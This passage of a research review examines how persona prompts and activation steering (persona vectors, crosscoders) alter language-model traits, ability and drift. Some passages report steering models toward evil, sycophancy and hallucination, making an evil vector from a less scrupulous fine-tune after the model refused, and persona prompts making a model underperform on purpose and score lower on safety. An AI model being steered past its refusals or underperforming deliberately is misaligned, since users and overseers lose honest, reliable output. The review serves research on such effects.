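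The comparison with people somewhat overstates how well the models do, because the prompts spread each trait evenly from one extreme to the other, while most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread tends to produce a higher correlation. A post about one's feelings is also close to a self-description. The experiment shows that trait prompts affect free writing, but a model can write a gloomy post and still give people the same advice.

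### Self-description and conduct

Models can be poor judges of their own behaviour even without a persona. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because psychologists have matching questionnaires for the person and an observer. Seven models with no persona rated themselves at 14.7 out of 36 on average. Three of the seven also acted as observers, and gave the models' written accounts of a working day an average rating of only 2.2. A prompt describing severe symptoms raised the self-rating to 29.0 and the observers' rating to 20.0. The prompt therefore changed the accounts a great deal, but the self-ratings were a poor guide to how the models wrote without it.

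Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-ratings with decisions. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then tested their conduct with tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones cost them.
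- **Social bias.** It matched words associated with different social groups to pleasant or unpleasant words.
- **Honesty.** It answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then stated its confidence again on reviewing the answers. One score compared confidence with accuracy, and another compared the two statements of confidence.
- **Sycophancy.** It answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score recorded whether it switched sides.

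Based on research in people, traits should relate to behaviour on these tasks in particular ways. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the relationships between the models' trait scores and their behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

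This part of the study is weaker evidence than it looks. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, testing, for example, whether GPT-4o gave way more often in runs where it rated itself slightly more agreeable than usual. But they had also found that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes its self-ratings more stable. Scores that hardly vary within a model can't predict much about its behaviour, even if the differences between models are real and important.

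Their second experiment avoids this problem, because a persona prompt changes the self-ratings a lot. They used three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable, then estimated from each model's scores whether the prompt had been present. In one typical result, each extra standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52, while an extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Across the three styles, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so one style may have had a modest effect. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the self-ratings but not risk-taking.

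Other prompts have changed behaviour substantially. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used the adjective method on GPT-4.1 and several open models. Their prompt for low conscientiousness described the model in terms such as "extremely irresponsible", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". With this prompt, three models scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on tests of ethics, truthfulness and other matters related to safety. High extraversion made models more likely to repeat common misconceptions on the TruthfulQA test. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1 and by 9.4 for Llama 3 70B, with little effect on general knowledge.

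Results were mixed in more ordinary situations. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and Su tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. The model read realistic problems from users, reasoned about each one, and chose advice from options that reflected different levels of a trait. The table shows how often it chose an option reflecting a high level of the trait, with and without a persona prompt.

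| Trait | No persona | Prompted high | Prompted low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 76% | 61% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 57% | 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 62% | 40% |

The prompt moved agreeableness, extraversion and openness in both directions. It could lower neuroticism but hardly raise it, even though neuroticism started at only 21%. A prompt for high conscientiousness left that trait slightly below its starting level of 87%, which had given it little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on altering features inside the model, which moved all five traits in both directions. These alterations also affected how well the model handled other social tasks. For example, greater agreeableness helped it manage anger but hurt its performance on several tasks that required it to take charge and get things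 done.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in how clearly the prompted trait applies to them. If a model is told to be outgoing, that instruction nearly determines whether it recommends a party or a quiet evening. A model told that it is careless and negligent can play the part on a multiple-choice test by answering incorrectly. The persona had little effect on moral dilemmas, where nothing indicates that an agreeable adviser should switch sides. On this reading, a prompt affects conduct when the host model connects the trait to the decision, whether or not the target model would. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the studies also differ in their models and in how extreme their prompts were.

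### How long a prompted character lasts

Most of these tests involve only one or two replies. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and continued each conversation for over 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, while others were ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The researchers asked the model test questions at ten different points in each conversation.

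The characters faded in both kinds of conversation. The models became worse at keeping to the character's style and knowledge, and their Big Five scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model without a persona. The fading was generally stronger with ordinary requests, so people who use a chatbot mostly for work will probably see more of it. Every conversation was well within the length the models could process, so the length limit doesn't explain the fading.

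Asking the model about its personality may not reveal the change. In the 18-turn conversations in *Stable Personas*, self-ratings for severe ADHD rose by 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18, while observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points. The observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models still drift from their assigned personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the persona. Four models rated every stretch of four messages for symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Some conversations ran without interruption, while in others the persona received one of several kinds of reminder.

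| Reminder | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| "Remember your persona", on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona prompt again, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| A correction written for the symptoms that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Repeating the whole prompt helped more than telling the model to remember it, but the ratings still fell by half. The specific corrections worked much better, reducing the rate of decline by 87% after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. Another model wrote these corrections by comparing the latest ratings with the first ones, symptom by symptom. Besides a settings menu, doing the same for a lost chatbot would require a record of how it behaved and a system that keeps checking the host model against that record.

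Part of the decline may come from the conversation rather than from the model losing the persona. A student who has already described losing his homework has less reason to mention it again, and the observers rated only the latest messages. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared free conversation with a fixed series of questions about lectures, group work and homework. The fixed questions reduced the drift by up to 97%, so the models could still behave in character when the conversation gave them reason to.

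ADHD is also a demanding test, because its symptoms are far from an assistant's usual manner. Personas with mild symptoms barely drifted in the earlier experiments. A setting that makes a friendly model slightly friendlier might drift much less than one that makes it play a student who can't concentrate.

The default character isn't fixed either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of models with no assigned persona through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in those about emotional problems or AI self-awareness. If a target model changed in this way over a long talk about grief, a faithful copy would have to change too, so a setting that kept the host's warmth constant would not reproduce that change.

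### What happens to ability

A persona prompt can also affect how well a model performs. In the most systematic comparison of traits, *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the activity of neurons, the individual units inside a model, instead of using prompts. They looked for neurons that were more active on text expressing a high or a low level of a trait. To induce high openness, they boosted the neurons associated with it and suppressed those associated with low openness. This left the weights unchanged, so the method is closer to activation steering than to the personality settings on ChatGPT's menu.

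They applied this to eight open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (another word for weights), all far smaller than the leading chatbots. Six benchmarks tested whether the models could follow precise instructions, answer expert questions, reason in several steps and solve arithmetic problems. For each trait, model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a gap:

Gap = accuracy with the trait high − accuracy with the trait low

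A trait's impact is the average size of this gap across models and benchmarks, regardless of sign. Its uniformity is the share of cases in which the gap has the same sign as the trait's average gap. If three cases have gaps of +20, +10 and −6 points, the impact is 12, the average gap is 8 and the uniformity is two thirds. A trait can have a large impact and low uniformity if it helps some models a lot and harms others just as much.

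| Trait | Impact (points) | Average gap (points) | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 11.96 | +11.17 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | 11.70 | +10.42 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.06 | +6.50 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.31 | +5.82 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | 4.00 | −1.86 | 57.1% |

Setting openness high rather than low changed accuracy by about 12 points on average, nearly always for the better. Conscientiousness had about half as large an effect, but it was almost as consistent. Neuroticism was the only trait for which the low setting did better on average, and its effect varied so much between models and tasks that it is hard to predict whether raising it will help or hurt.

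These figures compare two altered models with each other. Compared with the unaltered models, all ten personas improved average accuracy at following instructions by 11 to 15 points among the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all ten reduced accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The worst loss, 39.5 points, came from low extraversion. Since high and low agreeableness both helped with one task and both hurt the other, much of the effect probably comes from altering neurons, whatever the trait. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help test this. Comparing high with low removes any disturbance the two settings share, but the remaining gap may only reflect one setting disrupting the model more than the other.

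The effects also depend on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and arithmetic peaked at 7 billion parameters and had nearly disappeared at 14 billion, though the effect on following instructions remained. These results are poor grounds for expecting 12-point changes in a model like GPT-6.

Fitz and colleagues found that most of their trait prompts hardly changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The main exception was low conscientiousness, which lowered scores substantially. But when they combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B lost less than 3 points on MMLU, even though their scores on a test of everyday morality fell by 26 and 22 points. Fitz and colleagues suggest that the careless persona underperforms without losing competence. The combined result fits that explanation, because adding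 two more traits shouldn't restore knowledge that the low-conscientiousness prompt had removed.

An ordinary benchmark score measures performance under one set of instructions, so a lower score under a persona doesn't show whether the persona has changed what the model can do or only what it does by default. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems normally and 60 under a careless persona. If it solves 80 again when the user keeps the persona but adds "check your work", the persona changed only its default behaviour. If it stays at 60 whatever the user adds, the ability is unavailable while the persona is in place. In either case, removing the prompt restores the original model, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

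Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw something close to this recovery. Models given a persona were initially worse at following general instructions than the same models without one. As the personas faded during the interviews, the quality of the answers rose towards the normal level, so the models had evidently kept the ability throughout. This is little help to a user who wants both the character and the competence.

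### How the model reasons on the way

Two models can reach the same answer by reasoning very differently. One might check a calculation twice, or consider the user's motives before the facts. Someone who used a model to think through problems may miss its way of reasoning more than its tone.

None of these experiments measures how a persona prompt changes written reasoning. Han and colleagues excluded reasoning models and left them for future work. Chen, Wang and colleagues scored final answers, so a fall in accuracy on a reasoning benchmark could mean that the model took a different approach or made a mistake in its usual one. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because their model wrote out its reasoning before it chose, but they scored only its choices and whether its responses were usable. Their results show that a persona can change the model's advice. They don't show whether the model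 weighed different considerations or reached its usual view and then picked the option that suited its role.

To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same problems under several personas and compare its reasoning where the answers agree. They could count how often the model checks its work, abandons an approach or asks what the user really wants, then see whether those habits become more like the target model's. The test would be limited because a model's written reasoning isn't always a full account of how it reached its answer.

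### Does ChatGPT keep the same capabilities?

OpenAI tells users that they can change ChatGPT's vibe and keep its capabilities. If "capabilities" means what the model can do, the evidence mostly supports this. The settings appear to work through instructions, which don't change the model's weights, and most of the trait prompts that Fitz and colleagues tried barely affected general knowledge. The large losses in the April study came from altering neurons in small models, so they aren't evidence against OpenAI's claim.

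The statement is much more doubtful as a promise that ChatGPT will perform equally well under every setting. A prompt that only describes a personality low in conscientiousness can make a capable model do badly. ChatGPT has no setting for carelessness, but its enthusiasm setting is fairly close to extraversion. The prompt for high extraversion made GPT-4.1 less truthful, though its general knowledge barely changed. That prompt used the word "extremely" throughout, so choosing More for enthusiasm in a menu may have a much smaller effect. There is a separate dispute about whether warmth does similar harm.

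## Does each trait have its own control inside the model?

The effect of a persona prompt depends on how the host model interprets words such as "extremely talkative". Activation steering instead changes the numbers that the model computes as it writes. If every trait had its own direction among those numbers, developers could adjust each trait directly.

### Making a vector for a trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such a direction from a trait's name and a short description. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure in more detail:

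1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts. For sycophancy, one prompt in a pair might call for flattery and the other for candour.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations over each reply. They then average these results over all the replies to prompts that call for the trait, and separately over the rest.
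4. They subtract the second average from the first to get the persona vector, v.
5. While the model answers new questions, they multiply v by a strength α and add it to the activations at that layer: h' = h + αv.

Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of several thousand. If they average (5, 2) in sycophantic replies and (1, 1) in candid ones, v is (4, 1). Steering with α at 0.5 changes the activations (2, 3) to (4, 3.5). Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of replies have in common but keeps every average difference between them. If the sycophantic replies were also longer, and the second activation rose with length, steering might make replies longer as well as more flattering.

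Anthropic tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. To test whether each vector caused its trait or merely accompanied it, the researchers added the vector and watched what the model did. The model flattered the user when they added the sycophancy vector, and began talking about unethical acts when they added the evil vector. Activity along a vector before the model replied also predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

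*The Assistant Axis* applied the same procedure to 240 traits, including "acerbic" and "dramatic". Researchers can therefore make a vector for almost any trait they can name, but this doesn't give a model 240 independent controls. Izawa and colleagues studied attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from other parts of the text. In each of the two models, the same three heads contributed heavily to the vectors for all six traits they tested, from evil to humour.

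### How a trait responds to more steering

Raising α usually strengthens a trait only up to a point. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and tried values of α from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the trait score rose at first and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest values, where the text was too garbled to show much personality.

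Bas and Novak also tested steering against a plain instruction telling the same model to play the part. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 on how well they showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

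Steering worked as well as prompting for general tendencies like extraversion, but much worse for imitating particular people. Bas and Novak argue that this is because a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as what Curie discovered. Reproducing a discontinued chatbot is more like imitating Curie than making a model extraverted, because the chatbot's users remember its specific habits and opinions.

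Steering also made the replies less relevant and less coherent. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompted replies, and coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. These averages seem to include steering strengths far above what a sensible user would choose, so they probably overstate how much moderate steering harms replies.

Researchers disagree about how much steering reduces a model's general ability. Anthropic reports that steering models away from bad traits they had picked up in fine-tuning lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Izawa and colleagues steered the ordinary versions of the same two models and found that MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the models' free writing became incoherent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a model can do well on it without being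 able to write a coherent paragraph. The difference between the two results may come from the fine-tuning.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found far larger losses with feature steering, a related method that doesn't use persona vectors. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be more "educational" cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Plain prompts did much less damage. Some of the harm may be avoidable, since Izawa and colleagues kept replies more coherent by steering only the three heads they identified instead of the layer's whole output.

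### Asking for a particular amount of a trait

The same strength α can have little effect on one trait and overwhelm another, or affect two models very differently. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the user request a trait score instead. They measured the average score on ten questions at each of 13 strengths, fitted a rising curve, and used it to convert each requested score into a strength. For example, if a strength of 1 gave a score of 35 and 1.5 gave 55, a request for 45 would use 1.25.

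They mainly used this calibration with a small trained network that replaces a fixed vector. Given a description of the trait, the network computes a change suited to the current activations. They tested it on Anthropic's seven traits in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, requesting scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait. On ten new questions, the average scores were off by about 6 points in Llama and Qwen and 5 in Gemma.

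Those errors cover only the requests that the network could reach, which were 22 of 28 in Llama, 20 in Qwen and 14 in Gemma. For optimism, it could reach only one of the four levels in each model. The researchers never steered downwards, so they couldn't request less optimism than a model already had.

Plain persona vectors can be calibrated too, but less successfully. In a comparison on three traits in Qwen, they reached nine of twelve requested scores and were off by 8.2 points on average, while the network reached eleven and was off by 6.2. Plain vectors also had very uneven ranges. The table shows the highest average score each one reached while the replies' coherence stayed at 75 or above.

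| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 92.7 | 97.7 | 87.7 |
| Sycophancy | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucination | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Humour | 34.9 | 69.8 | 73.2 |
| Apathy | 24.7 | 62.3 | 11.3 |
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Impoliteness | 1.4 | 29.5 | 52.9 |

If a target model scored 60 for humour, a Llama host steered this way would reach only 35 before its writing deteriorated. The choice of layer may be part of the problem, since Jin and colleagues steered all three models at layer 20, while layer 16 had worked best for Llama in Anthropic's tests.

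Replies can average a sycophancy score of 40 even if some are very sycophantic and others aren't sycophantic at all. Jin and colleagues print Llama's responses to a user who believes smartphones have made people worse at handling boredom. With a requested sycophancy of 20, the reply scored 15. With requests of 40, 60 and 80, the replies scored 83, 86 and 84. These are single examples, but on this question the score jumped between requests of 20 and 40 and then barely changed.

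### Traits that hardly move

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 before steering and full-strength steering added no more than 10 points. They called a trait steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. They called a trait intractable if it started low and hardly rose, or if they couldn't make a usable vector for it.

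In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and six were intractable. Patience was natural in both models, as were all nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Steering was best at adding what the models' training had discouraged, such as exaggeration, invented facts and flattery.

The natural category is partly a result of the scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can't rise by 10 points. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test systematically whether steering could lower these traits, so the experiment doesn't show that they are fixed. Lowering them would matter to someone whose host is more patient or more agreeable than the target.

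A model may have a direction for a trait even when researchers fail to make a vector for it. Evil was one of the six traits for which they failed in gpt-oss. In that case, the model refused to write the examples that the procedure requires. Zeng and colleagues instead made the vector from a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. Adding it to the original model brought the average evil score to 62, although the model sometimes recognized in its written reasoning what it was doing and changed course.

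The best layer also differed, and was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for showing a model's tendencies than for adjusting them individually.

### Why a constant push differs from an instruction

A model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, and a plain persona vector applies the same push at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) asked whether prompts work the same way. They had a model write replies under an instruction to show a trait such as sycophancy, then fed the model the same text without the instruction and compared the activations. The instruction had changed the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at all at others.

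They therefore trained a form of steering that varies its own strength:

h' = h + α λ(h) v

The steering strength λ(h) is computed from the current activations, so it can be large at one token and zero at the next. This method worked better than constant steering on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them.

A constant vector may add different amounts of warmth to different replies, because the layers after it process the changed activations differently in each context, but the developer can't control where the warmth goes. The formula with λ allows that control. A developer could in principle train λ on the target model's replies to match when the target is warm. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained it to imitate the host's own response to a prompt, so it reproduced the host's pattern of when to show the trait.

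### Context, persona and language

A personality setting should keep working when the user changes the task, asks for role-play or switches to another language. Each of these changes can weaken a vector's effect.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The model filled in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. It then answered ordinary questions in character while the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait they fitted the formula

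s = w · a + b

where s is a character's trait score, a is the average of the activations for characters with that score, b is a constant, and w is the direction that best predicts the score. The five directions were nearly orthogonal. They also worked well as detectors, since they cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

Steering along these directions was less reliable. The researchers gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. Turning up the extraversion direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted, in uneven jumps. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, no amount of steering toward extraversion or introversion changed the answers. The researchers saw little effect in open-ended writing.

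This experiment used a weaker form of steering than most others. Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last token of the user's input, while Izawa and colleagues steered every token of the reply. The test with a character description also covered only one trait. So the experiment doesn't prove that a prompt will always override a persona vector. It does show that a direction can be excellent for detecting a trait but poor for controlling it. Real conversations also include personal context that could compete with a setting, such as saved memories, custom instructions and the user's earlier messages.

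A trait vector's effect depends on the task, even without a competing character. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing traits to tasks outside the setting where the researchers had made and tuned them, and their effects changed considerably. More traits weakened badly in summaries than in other tasks, perhaps because a summary leaves little room for personal style, while a vector for tweet-style writing became stronger. A user who tuned such a setting in casual conversation might find it too weak for summarising a report.

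Role-play can change how the model represents the trait itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compared vectors made for the same traits while the model played different personas. The vector for assertiveness, for example, varied with the persona, and these differences corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering. Researchers usually make vectors from the model's default assistant character, so a setting built that way may become less accurate when the user asks for a stern tutor or a fictional detective.

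Some things inside a model depend less on the persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a single direction that represented a model's preferences between tasks. Using it to favour one task over another controlled the choice almost completely under every persona tested. But when the researchers used it to make just one of two harmless tasks more appealing, the default assistant still chose that task only about half the time, while an evil persona chose it over 70% of the time. A preference between tasks isn't a trait like warmth, but the result suggests that one control can work across personas and affect some more than others.

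Language poses a similar problem. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the characters it plays, known as the Assistant Axis. They found this direction separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, then compared each with the English one using cosine similarity:

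cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This similarity equals 1 if the vectors u and v point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two separate English runs gave directions with a similarity of 0.969. Between English and the other languages, the similarity averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally differed more from English, although Chinese reached only 0.621 despite being plentiful online.

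Cosine similarity also measures how much of a push along one vector goes in the direction of the other. Pushing the activations 1 unit along the English axis moves them only 0.378 units along the Swahili axis, and √(1 − 0.378²), or about 0.93, units at right angles to it. Most of the push therefore changes something other than the Swahili version of the assistant character. The same push moves the activations 0.91 units along the Spanish axis and 0.41 units at right angles to it.

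These figures don't correspond directly to behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from its assistant character in nine languages, using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful replies by only 2.1 percentage points. The study also relied on machine translations that no person had checked, and the Assistant Axis isn't a vector for warmth or any other single trait. Still, a developer who has calibrated a personality setting in English can't assume that it has the same effect in Swahili.

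### Moving a trait from one model to another

Someone trying to copy a character would have to translate a trait vector from the target before adding it to the host. Two models can have different numbers of activations, and the same position in the list of activations can mean different things in each.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) translated persona vectors from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is a neural network that learns a common list of features for two models. Each shared feature stands for a recurring pattern, such as flattering language, and has one vector in Llama and another in Qwen. The researchers trained theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, taken from the two models as they processed the same text.

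They made persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama by Anthropic's method. For each, they found the shared features whose Llama vectors pointed most nearly the same way, then combined those features' Qwen vectors:

v_Qwen = Σ cᵢqᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here qᵢ is the Qwen vector of feature i, and cᵢ is the cosine similarity between that feature's Llama vector and the persona vector. The highest similarity between any single feature and any of the three traits was only 0.38, so each trait was a mixture of features. The features closest to the evil vector included ones for descriptions of torture, the language of manipulation, and dramatic philosophical prose.

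All three traits carried over. The sycophancy vector made both models flatter the user in what Jiralerspong and Bricken call a strikingly similar way. The hallucination vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made both malicious, but Llama became dark and nihilistic, while Qwen became manipulative and predatory. A judge that scored only how evil the responses were might well have given both models the same score.

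This is the most direct example so far of one trait setting producing two different characters, but the evidence is limited. Jiralerspong and Bricken show sample replies without scores, so it is unclear whether the two models were equally evil. The translation might also have caused some of the difference by giving more weight to manipulation than the original vector did. Comparing the replies with those from an evil vector made in Qwen itself would help separate these explanations.

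Better translation may reduce such differences. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared translated steering vectors with ones made directly in the host model. With its best translation method, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on average for how faithfully they produced the intended concept. That is encouraging for moving a trait between models, but it doesn't show that both models would express the trait in the same way.

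Some parts of one model's character may have no counterpart in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of their crosscoder's features for each model alone. Qwen's included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Changing the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive Chinese topics up or down, and strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. The crosscoder sometimes labels a shared feature as exclusive, so the other model may not lack these two entirely. But matching Llama to Qwen on evil, sycophancy and hallucination probably wouldn't make it answer a question about Tiananmen Square as Qwen does.

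## Can several traits be set at once without disturbing each other?

Copying a character means changing several traits at once. A host might need more humour and less enthusiasm, with no change in warmth. These adjustments are of little use if each one undoes the others. Researchers often steer one trait and measure only that one, so their results don't show whether the other traits changed too. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), for example, tuned the Big Five one at a time and left the effects on the other four for future work.

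### Overlapping vectors

Cosine similarity shows how much two traits' vectors overlap. Suppose u and v are steering vectors for warmth and humour, each 1 unit long, with a cosine similarity of 0.4. The model's position along the humour vector is the product h · v, where h is the activations. If a developer moves the activations 5 units along the warmth vector, that position becomes

(h + 5u) · v = h · v + 5(u · v) = h · v + 5 × 0.4 = h · v + 2

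So the model has also moved 2 units along humour, although nobody asked for that. If the cosine were −0.4, it would have moved 2 units the other way, and if the vectors were orthogonal, it wouldn't have moved along humour.

The developer can cancel this overlap by adding 5.95 units of the warmth vector and subtracting 2.38 units of the humour vector, which moves the activations exactly 5 units along warmth and none along humour. If the cosine were 0.9, the same result would take adding 26.3 units of warmth and subtracting 23.7 of humour. These two changes mostly cancel each other, but the activations still move 11.5 units in total, compared with 5.5 when the cosine is 0.4. Large changes to the activations tend to garble the text, so heavily overlapping traits are harder to separate.

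Orthogonal vectors can interfere too, because the changed activations pass through later layers that are not linear. The effect of two changes together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a unit in a later layer might add the positions along warmth and humour, subtract 4, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 when one trait is at 3 and the other is at 0, but 2 when both are at 3. If that unit makes the model tease the user, raising both traits from 0 to 3 produces teasing that raising only one doesn't. If the conversation has already brought humour to 3, raising warmth to 3 also produces the teasing.

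### Adding and subtracting traits

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for independent controls. They used Anthropic's procedure to make ten vectors in Qwen2.5 7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They argue that the vectors are approximately orthogonal and obey ordinary arithmetic, and that a developer can therefore multiply a vector to strengthen a trait, add vectors to combine traits and subtract one to suppress a trait.

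In a test of combined traits, the steered model responded to everyday situations and GPT-4.1 mini scored its replies. On a sample of 200 replies, these scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

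In a more careful test, they held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. On average, each unit of the compassionate vector added 5.3 points to agreeableness and 0.6 to extraversion, and the pattern was the same at the four neighbouring layers. This is encouraging because these are probably the Big Five traits closest to ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm settings. However, the model already scored 91 for agreeableness before they added the compassionate vector, so the test covered only high levels of agreeableness.

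Their best-known result is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because it measures how far a trait can move, not whether the other traits stay where they were. On a test called PersonalityBench, Llama 3 8B averaged 9.60 out of 10 with steering, 9.61 with fine-tuning and 8.39 with a simple prompt. Each score is the sum of marks out of 5 for the two ends of one trait, which the researchers steered separately.

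Some of the vectors also overlap more than "approximately orthogonal" suggests. The cosine similarity was 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and 0.601 between nervous and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute such overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the model's training text, and argue that the resulting side effects are small and predictable. When they raised the nervous vector to a strength of 2, the model's nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. They also measured how much the inventive and nervous vectors each raised carelessness. Adding those effects predicted a carelessness score of 11.2 for the two vectors together, which matched the model's actual score.

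The rise in carelessness is much smaller than the geometry suggests. If the nervous and careless vectors are about equally long, moving 2 units along the nervous vector also moves the activations about 1.2 units along the careless one. Moving 1 unit along the careless vector itself raised carelessness to 83.8, but the nervous vector raised it only to 18.2. Traits can evidently be more independent in behaviour than their vectors are.

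Some side effects fell outside the Big Five. Without steering, Qwen gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8% and the careless one to 29.1%, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. These differences are small and some may be due to chance, but they suggest that a host adjusted to match the target's inventiveness might also refuse slightly less often.

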